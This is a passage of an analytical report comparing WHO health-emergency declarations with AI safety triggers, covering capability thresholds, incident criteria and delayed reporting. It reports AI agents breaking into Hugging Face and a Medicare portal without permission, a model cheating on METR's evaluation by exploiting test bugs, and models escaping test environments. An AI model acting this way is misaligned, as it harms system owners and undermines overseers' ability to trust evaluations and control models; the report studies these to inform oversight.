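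Tedros first declared an emergency without the committee's support over mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash. In July 2022, nine members opposed a declaration and six favoured it. By then WHO had counted more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, but only five deaths. When Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, the totals were about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. The disease was spreading internationally in a new way, as he had announced, but few people died of it. New cases began to fall within weeks of the declaration. Vaccination, more cautious behaviour and growing immunity among those most exposed can all explain the fall, and nobody can say how much the declaration contributed.

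Consulting a committee can be quick, as Chan's two-day decision in 2009 showed. The delays of 2019 and 2020 happened because committees met in good time but did not recommend declaring an emergency.

### Declaring first in 2026

On 5 May 2026 WHO learned of unexplained deaths in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in Ituri, the province north of North Kivu. According to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, four health workers there had died within four days. The local test for Ebola was negative. The national laboratory in Kinshasa then tested samples and on 14 May identified Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind the 2014 epidemic. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for it. Congo's health ministry declared an outbreak on 15 May, and two days later Tedros declared a PHEIC.

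He based the declaration on eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, and two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the text of the declaration, explains why such small numbers were alarming. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested that many untested patients also had the virus. The two people in Kampala had both come from Congo but had no apparent link to each other, and doctors confirmed their infections within 24 hours. If one in 200 infected people travelled to Kampala, to use an invented figure, two such travellers would imply about 400 infections. WHO concluded that the outbreak was potentially much larger than reported.

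Tedros was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee, though the Regulations already allowed it. Under Article 12, the Director-General consults the government of the affected country. If it agrees that there is an emergency, he needs the committee's views only on what other countries should do. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, he must also ask the committee whether there is an emergency. Tedros consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, and the declaration thanked both governments for their frankness. Guinea's government had been much less open in 2014. The quick route is therefore least available when a government wants to hide an outbreak, which is also when outsiders most need a warning.

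The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Declaring first saved at most two days. It also removed the risk that a divided committee would delay the decision, which mattered more than the time saved, given what had happened in 2019 and 2020.

Declaring an emergency before the committee meets makes the committee a weaker check. Members who disagreed would have to contradict the Director-General in public while governments were already acting on his declaration. He would then have to withdraw it or stand by it against expert advice, and either would damage WHO's credibility. The case for declaring was so strong in 2026 that the committee's agreement is little evidence of how it would behave in a doubtful case.

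Speed also led to small errors. According to WHO (2026), Tedros spoke of 13 confirmed cases on 15 May, apparently mistaking the number of samples for the number of positive results. The declaration at first included a confirmed case in Kinshasa that was negative on a second test. WHO corrected the text the same day and added a note explaining the change. Neither error affected the conclusion. The note was an improvement on 2009, when WHO changed its web pages without explanation.

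### How long the virus had spread unseen

Estimates of when the outbreak began moved earlier as evidence came in. The first patient investigators could identify, a volunteer health worker in the city of Bunia, fell ill on 24 April. On 20 May a WHO official said the outbreak had probably started a couple of months earlier. A preliminary analysis of ten virus genomes dated their common ancestor to early to mid-March. By August WHO's Africa director, Mohamed Janabi, was saying that genetic sequencing pointed to a start three months before the declaration, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026).

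If that is right, the detection delay was as long as in 2014, and only the decision was faster.

| | 2014 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection delay** | 12 to 16 weeks | About 13 weeks |
| **Decision delay** | 138 days | 3 days |
| **Cases on record at the declaration** | 1,779 | 256, of which 246 were only suspected |

A rough calculation shows how much each part of the delay mattered. Insurance Journal (2026) reports an estimate by researchers that the true number of cases in May may have exceeded 800. If the outbreak started with one infection in mid-February and had reached 800 by 20 May, cases doubled about every ten days. At a steady rate of growth, the numbers would have been:

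| Date | Event | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|
| **5 April** | A month before the first signal | 30 |
| **5 May** | WHO receives the first signal | 280 |
| **14 May** | The laboratory identifies the virus | 520 |
| **17 May** | Tedros declares a PHEIC | 650 |
| **19 May** | The committee meets | 750 |

Real outbreaks don't grow so evenly, and both the starting date and the figure of 800 are uncertain, but the comparison would hold even if either were far off. A declaration before the committee met would have come about 100 cases earlier, whereas a signal one month sooner would have come when there were only about 30 cases to trace.

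The nine-day delay between the signal and the laboratory result also did a lot of harm, since cases nearly doubled in that time. Health workers use the GeneXpert, the machine in Bunia, to detect the Zaire species of Ebola virus, which is the usual cause of outbreaks in Congo, but it cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. A negative result is equally likely whether or not the patient has Bundibugyo, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's estimate. But people who see "negative for Ebola" may well stop looking. In the weeks before the outbreak came to light, a surveillance programme had recorded four other reports of suspected haemorrhagic fever in the region with negative tests. Nobody has established whether any of them were part of the outbreak.

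Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said WHO had been "a little late" in identifying the outbreak. Tedros replied that each country was responsible for detecting outbreaks and WHO could only help, according to Global News. He blamed the war in Ituri, where fighting had recently displaced more than 100,000 people, including health workers. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the closure of the US aid agency USAID in 2025 had weakened outbreak detection. The closure may have contributed to the delay, but the war and the unsuitable test would have slowed detection even with full funding.

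### What the declaration released

Some help arrived within days. Global News reports that by 20 May WHO had raised its emergency funding for the outbreak to $3.9 million and the United States had contributed $13 million. The US government also said it would prioritize funding for 50 emergency clinics. Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people. On 22 May WHO issued formal recommendations, and more than 1,300 people took part in a consultation on research into the virus, recorded in ANRS MIE's *Emergency Scientific Consultation on the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Outbreak* (2026).

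It is unclear how much of this the declaration caused. WHO had released its first $500,000 on 15 May, so it did not need a PHEIC to spend money. Uganda had two patients in its capital, so it had good reason to cancel a mass gathering anyway. A declaration does not oblige governments to pay anything, and WHO had little money of its own. allAfrica reports that member states owed WHO nearly $360 million in unpaid contributions at the end of 2025.

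The early sums were also tiny compared with what the outbreak later required. In November, WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, published a six-month plan that needed $1.576 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000*. WHO's $3.9 million and the American $13 million together were about 1 percent of that. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a small outbreak needs less money than a large one, but it suggests that donors might usefully have spent much more in May.

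### Why the epidemic kept growing

The table gives WHO's counts for Congo. The 3 June figure comes from a WHO briefing (2026), and the 24 June figure from *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*. The August figure is from Tedros's speech to the Emergency Committee, in allAfrica's *L'OMS sonne l'alarme face à l'épidémie d'Ebola Bundibugyo*. The later rows come, in order, from The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026), ThisDay's *Ebola* (2026), Libnanews' *Ebola in DRC* and Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000*.

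| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **3 June** | 344 | 60 |
| **24 June** | 1,000 | 254 |
| **August** | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,300 |
| **23 September** | 7,890 | 3,799 |
| **3 November** | 10,668 | 5,198 |
| **17 November** | More than 11,000 | 5,400 |
| **29 November** | 12,366 | 6,082 |

Tedros gave the figures for 17 November in his opening remarks to the committee, and slightly higher ones, 11,300 cases and 5,500 deaths, at a press briefing the same day. The early increase partly reflects laboratories working through a backlog of samples. Between late September and early November, Congo confirmed about 470 new cases a week, so by then the outbreak was growing steadily rather than exponentially. WHO kept the PHEIC in place in November.

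In the 17 weeks after Chan's 2014 declaration, reported cases rose almost tenfold. If about 800 people really had the virus in May 2026, the 7,890 cases confirmed by 23 September, 18 weeks after Tedros's declaration, were also about a tenfold increase. The two counts are not fully comparable, because the one from 2014 includes unconfirmed cases. But they suggest that the quick decision let responders start with a smaller outbreak, which then grew by about the same factor as the earlier one. Tedros told the committee in August that the epidemic had a considerable head start and that responders were still trying to catch up.

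Stopping Ebola depends on tracing contacts, and in Congo health workers were missing most of them. Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, said in November that more than 80 percent of new cases were people who had not been on any contact list. At about the same time, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control reported that health workers were following up 81.6 percent of identified contacts. Both figures can be true because the second excludes contacts who were never identified, so a reader who saw only that figure might think the response was going fairly well.

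The deaths are evidence of the same problem. Of the 512 deaths WHO reported between 21 October and early November, 335 occurred in communities and 177 in treatment centres. People who die at home have usually spent their most infectious days among relatives, and Tedros said each community death meant a chain of transmission nobody had yet identified.

A shortage of beds does not seem to explain this, at least by the autumn. Julien Harneis, the UN's senior Ebola coordinator, said in *DR Congo Ebola Response Making Progress, but More Support Urgently Needed* (2026) that responders had started with about 900 beds and added 440 in the month before mid-September. By November there were nearly 2,000 beds, and the number of laboratories able to test for the virus had risen from two to more than two dozen, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting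 Ebola Outbreak* (2026). In Bunia, new cases had halved and treatment centres had spare beds. Responders had brought most of the other early centres of the outbreak under control, but by then the virus had reached 67 health zones in eight provinces. Opening treatment centres a month earlier might have helped much more in May than in November.

War made every part of the work harder. Libnanews reports that an attack on Cantine-Aloya killed 66 civilians, including three caregivers, and that health workers lost track of more than 1,000 contacts as a result. Late pay for health workers caused tension and slowed the response. In September, Harneis praised the coordination between Congo's government, UN agencies and charities. Two months later, Kaseya called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure". They may both be right, since Harneis was describing work on the ground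 and Kaseya the supply of money. Médecins Sans Frontières considered the response in North Kivu too slow.

Uganda had the same virus and came under the same declaration as Congo, yet recorded only 20 cases and two deaths. According to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July when the committee met in August. It had activated its national task force on 16 May, the day before the PHEIC was declared. Its task was also easier, because it began with two known patients in a peaceful capital, while Congo began with hundreds of unknown ones in a war zone. Like Nigeria in 2014, and unlike Guinea, Uganda found the virus early and stopped it.

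For that earlier stage, WHO recommended in May 2026 that Congo's neighbours treat a single suspected case, or even a cluster of unexplained deaths, as a health emergency and investigate within 24 hours. This is in effect a graded alert with a very low threshold for its first level. Most such clusters will have another cause, but investigating them costs little. The deaths of four health workers in Mongbwalu would have met the condition, though investigators would still have needed a test that could detect the virus.

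## False, missed and late alarms about AI so far

AI developers and lawmakers use two kinds of trigger. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection, even if it has not harmed anyone. The developer tests each new model to see whether it has reached that level. An *incident threshold* describes an event that somebody has to report, such as an AI system contributing to a death.

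OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and the level above is "Critical". OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean, so it is its own certifier. The European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models, set thresholds for incidents.

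| | Capability threshold | Incident threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarm** | The developer declares an ability that the model lacks | Somebody reports an AI incident in which AI played no part |
| **Missed alarm** | The model has the ability, but the tests don't reveal it | An AI system does serious harm that meets none of the written conditions |
| **Late alarm** | The developer finds the ability after people have begun using the model | The report arrives after the damage has spread |

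Errors about capability are harder to confirm afterwards. If nobody uses a model to make a weapon, the model may have lacked the ability, its safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Tests are also better at showing that an ability exists than that it doesn't. ChatGPT agent is a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. In its system card (a safety report), OpenAI calls the test results a lower bound because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more ability. Scores can also overstate ability, since a model with web access may look up the answers.

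### The precaution over ChatGPT agent

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, it treated the model as having High capability in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could push a model over it.

The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40 percent. It did better than those models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols but worse than the typical expert. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

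Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly help people with laboratory experience. They expected beginners to need practical skills the model couldn't supply, and some of its mistakes could have set back even semi-experienced users by months. Their views are rather weak support for a threshold that concerns novices, although they did worry about a resourceful, persistent novice.

The declaration activated safeguards but did not stop the release. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging possibly unsafe requests for expert review. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. Three weeks after the declaration, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, a version of its next main model, as High for the same reason and in almost the same words.

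### What the biology trial found

While OpenAI was making these decisions, researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were testing whether AI models helped novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI, and 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

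Together, the five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed all three central tasks** | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| **Completed the cell culture task** | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with AI got further overall, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any other resource.

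The trial was too small because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. They calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting one that tripled them.

### Whether the precaution was a false alarm

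These figures give a rough estimate of how much the trial should change someone's mind. The trial had a 27 percent chance of finding nothing significant if such models triple a novice's odds of success, and about a 95 percent chance if they make no difference. The result therefore cuts the odds of a tripling by a factor of 3.5, so someone who had put its probability at 30 percent should lower it to 11 percent. Someone who had put the chance of a doubling at 30 percent should lower it only to 22 percent. Both figures exceed the 5 percent threshold used in earlier examples, so either would still justify the precaution.

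The trial also tested something slightly different from what OpenAI declared. ChatGPT agent was not among the models participants used. The trial measured how novices did on average, but the danger may come from one unusually determined person in a thousand, and a group of 77 would probably not include such a person. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, so a real attacker would face obstacles the trial left out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

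ChatGPT agent may well have lacked the ability that OpenAI declared. The decision was still reasonable, because the possible harm was enormous and the burden of the precaution was fairly small. That burden probably fell mainly on biologists whose legitimate questions the safeguards blocked. The declaration may also have been early rather than false. If a slightly better model would have crossed the threshold six months later, the error led to six months of unnecessary safeguards.

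Feedback of this kind comes too slowly to guide the certifier. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, seven months after the declaration, and note that better tools for biology had appeared since the trial. A certifier that waited for such a trial before each declaration would be judging models that people had stopped using.

### Accusations of crying wolf

People have accused AI developers of exaggerating danger since before ChatGPT existed. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because it feared people would misuse it. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher then at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

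More recent critics have focused on motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would suit it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company supported SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its heaviest requirements. In November Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made an accusation similar to Sacks's after Anthropic reported that state-backed hackers had used its model Claude for espionage.

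OpenAI's staff defended the biology precaution on different grounds. One said publicly that releasing ChatGPT agent without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that the model was dangerous. Fortune reports that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, also conceded that there was no definitive evidence. Their defense follows the cost-loss rule, which answers the charge that the warning was unproven but not the charge that it was self-serving, since a company can profit from advertising how powerful its product is.

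A self-serving warning can still be true, so what a company gave up by issuing it is more informative than the company's motives alone. In the evacuation game described earlier, people had more reason to believe an authority that lost something by giving an order. By this standard, the ChatGPT agent declaration is weak evidence of danger, because OpenAI released the product anyway. A declaration that delays a product is stronger evidence, though a company might also welcome an excuse for a delay it needed for other reasons.

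It is unclear whether these episodes have made anyone less responsive. The evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from storms and experimental games, in which people eventually learn whether the danger was real. People who hear that a model might help a novice make a weapon rarely find out, so sceptics can keep calling the warning false while developers defend it.

### A reading anywhere between 11 and 270 hours

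Sometimes even the test result is in doubt. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried in June to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which here means that it exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

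| Cheating attempts scored as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures** (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Missing data** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Successes** | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The middle interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, partly because the test contains few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

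Suppose a government had set a trigger at 40 hours, about one working week. The model would have been far below it by METR's usual method and far above it if cheating counted as success. Neither method is obviously right, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but cheating on a hard test may itself take considerable skill. If the trigger did not specify how to score cheating, the certifier could choose the method after seeing the result of each.

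METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside measurement is most useful when it does not depend on the developer's figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

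METR took some comfort from seeing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in reported misbehaviour could mislead a certifier, as the fall in reported Ebola cases misled WHO in the spring of 2014.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

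To find out how incident thresholds fail, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance, nuclear safety and computer security. Their criteria, slightly simplified, ask:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, e.g. because it is military?
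3. Did AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did a model's weights get out, or did the developer lose control of a model? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they should count together?
5. Did a recognised kind of harm occur, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
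6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues use "near miss" to mean a narrowly averted incident, whether or not anyone gave a warning.

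The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking what evidence had been available at each stage and whether small changes to the facts would have altered the result. They classified each incident as "escalate" (countries needed to coordinate), "alert" (countries should share information or support) or "discard" (no international response was necessary).

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
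|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used an Anthropic programming tool for espionage | Escalate | Met the condition for immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Linked campaigns that crossed borders |
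| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Linked campaigns that crossed borders |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | A wider risk without severe harm |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
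| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |

These outcomes come from the researchers' own criteria, so they do not show what any law would have required. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents where AI's role was clear.

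Two of the three discarded cases are worth reconsidering. Help with a biological or chemical weapon is supposed to bring immediate escalation, but only after somebody establishes that AI was a cause. Nobody had done so in the ricin case, so the incident never reached the third question. This order is risky if establishing the cause takes weeks. The school shooting is arguably the clearest missed alarm in the table, because a company's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations. The criteria exclude it because they cover only what AI caused, not what a developer knew.

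The severity scale also has no way to combine scores across categories, which was a problem in the two cases of cumulative harm. The images and the psychological harm each scored 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any. Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases after judging the harm in aggregate, but another assessor applying the scale strictly might not have. They acknowledge that assessors could disagree.

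The stress test can reveal missed alarms but provides very little evidence about false ones. To estimate a false alarm rate, the researchers would have needed to include many ordinary software faults and harmless oddities. A rule that escalated every case would have done well on most of their ten cases.

### Why the laws could miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in existing rules, including the AI Act and SB 53 as they stood in April 2026. The most serious is waiting for confirmed harm. As they read the AI Act, all four categories of "serious incident" require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, the escape of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage. The developer may know within hours that somebody has copied the weights, but any harm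 will probably happen on computers it cannot see.

Gomez and colleagues find one trigger in SB 53 that does not require harm to have occurred: a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls. The International Health Regulations go much further, requiring a country to notify WHO of a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people die. Gomez and colleagues would treat an AI incident the same way if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

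Judging each incident alone is another weakness. Grok's users made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. Each image might count as a moderate harm, even though millions of them together are a severe one. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. DORA, the EU's rules for computer failures at financial companies, requires companies to combine related failures with the same root cause.

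Some thresholds are also impossible to apply quickly. The AI Act's definition includes infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer would have to list those laws, work out what violates each one and find signs of violations in its own data, possibly during an emergency. SB 53 is much more precise, with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. But a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall short of both. DORA uses lower figures that companies can measure, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

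The last weakness concerns ongoing harms with no clear start. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Treating that level as an incident would keep the alarm on permanently, but ignoring it would mean never raising one. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which accept a normal level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it. A change-detection method such as CUSUM could then detect an abnormal rise. But developers would first have to agree on what to count, publish figures continuously and collect enough data to establish a normal level.

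For most kinds of incident, the developer sees the danger first and has the least to gain from reporting it. Requiring developers to report would still miss some incidents. Gomez and Machado report in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

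### Late notice in 2026

OpenAI's agents carried out two intrusions in the summer of 2026. The first to become public was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

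Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July, which may refer to a later stage of the same attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and informed the public on 21 July. OpenAI told others quickly, but it had noticed nothing until six days after the attack ended. By then, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and disclosed it publicly.

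The other intrusion happened earlier but became known much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **19 June** | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
| **12 August** | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
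| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| **11 September** | The agency's staff notice the email |
| **15 September** | They confirm the weakness, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| **19 September** | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

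Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date of the breach as 18 June, which it still was in the United States when the breach occurred. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He also said there was no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal Medicare information.

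The portal closed 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took about 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and Services Australia took the last five. The search was difficult because OpenAI was reviewing billions of past agent runs, but the 29-day reporting delay is harder to excuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that cites OpenAI's own account, reports that OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before sending a detailed report, and that the company now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told an Australian inquiry its initial responses "fell short".

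Once OpenAI knew that its agent had entered a government system without permission, almost nothing else it could have learned would have justified not telling the system's owner. A two-line message in August, with details to follow, would have let Services Australia close the portal four weeks earlier.

The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency then rated the incident "low" in impact, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it. Officials also worried that OpenAI would publicise the breach before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to do so without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline since 15 September, so there was less reason to keep the weakness secret until it was fixed.

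OpenAI informed Hugging Face within a day of noticing suspicious activity, but took at least 29 days to inform Services Australia. Hugging Face already knew about its intrusion and had reported it to the police, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet, whereas Services Australia depended entirely on OpenAI to tell it. A rule that applies only after death, injury or property damage would probably not have set a deadline in this case. Gomez and colleagues' criteria would arguably have called for immediate escalation of the breach as a loss of control.

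### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI acted much faster that summer on a capability threshold. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI made three statements about whether its forthcoming model Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level:

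- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule it out.
- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company now believed Astra met it.

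OpenAI reached the first conclusion the night before publishing it. It began tightening security around Astra, paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements, and monitored the model's actions for signs of danger. If OpenAI had waited for the firmer finding, people inside the company could have kept using Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days.

The August announcement is also harder to prove wrong than the one of 1 September. "Cannot rule out" is true whether the probability is 3 percent or 80 percent, so nobody can easily call it a false alarm, and readers can't tell how worried to be. Including a probability would have made the early notice more useful. The September statement makes a definite claim that other testers could challenge. OpenAI did follow the August notice with a finding, whereas in biology its next step after the precaution over ChatGPT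 agent was to repeat the precaution for another model.

OpenAI also accepted more disruption with its warning about Astra than with its warning about ChatGPT agent. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it expected the new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. That makes the Astra warning more believable, but OpenAI still wrote the threshold and judged its own model against it. The expert tests it described involved a browser and an operating system, and how many systems count as "many" is a matter of judgment.

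OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, took no part in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had therefore never given that rating to the agents that broke in. Either the tests missed how capable those agents were, or AI systems can do serious damage well below the Critical threshold. The second explanation seems more likely, because one intrusion falls far short of what the threshold describes. A certifier that watched only for Critical models would have had no reason to raise an alarm before the attack.

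## How a certifier of AI triggers can balance speed and credibility

In November 2026 a California state agency proposed letting officials order an immediate stop to an AI model that threatens a catastrophe. The proposal is not law, but under it these officials would certify AI emergencies and would have to decide how sure to be before ordering a stop. There are good arguments both for declaring early and for waiting, but each depends on premises that hold in only some AI emergencies.

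### The argument for declaring early

A certifier should declare early if the danger grows while it waits, a mistaken halt can be undone, and one false alarm would only slightly reduce trust in it.

The danger grows fastest once an AI system is acting outside its developer's control. Agents that break into one company, for example, may find passwords there that let them into others. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of enough resources before anyone detects the risk. But if a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a test, keeps the model on its own machines and lets few people use it, the model will be about as dangerous next month as it is today. The danger jumps when the developer releases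 the model or somebody steals its weights. A certifier can know the release date in advance, but not the date of a theft.

Slow decisions also go out of date. According to Business Standard, METR found that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A certifier that spends six months on one model may finish after the developer has replaced it with a more capable one.

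Developers have paused AI systems and restarted them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google, which temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people in February 2024. But restarting a model does not undo the harm to a hospital that was relying on it, or give a developer back its lead over competitors. OpenAI said that its pause in September 2026 hurt its competitive position. Governments can also be slow to give up emergency powers, so how reversible a halt is depends on the procedure for ending it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in October 2026 that a 1945 law had let Michigan's governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely, until the state's supreme court struck it down during the COVID-19 pandemic.

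The evidence that one false alarm does little damage to trust comes mostly from people who receive frequent storm warnings. A mistake in the first declaration of an AI emergency could do more damage, because people would have no earlier declarations to judge the certifier by, and the company it stopped would have the money and the motive to keep the mistake in the news. But AI incidents are no longer rare. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. A certifier that published a finding on each case would soon have a record, and one mistake among 30 findings would matter much less than a mistake in its only declaration.

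### The argument for waiting

A certifier should wait if a first false alarm could permanently discredit it, a halt would put those who stop at a disadvantage to rivals who carry on, and better evidence will arrive soon.

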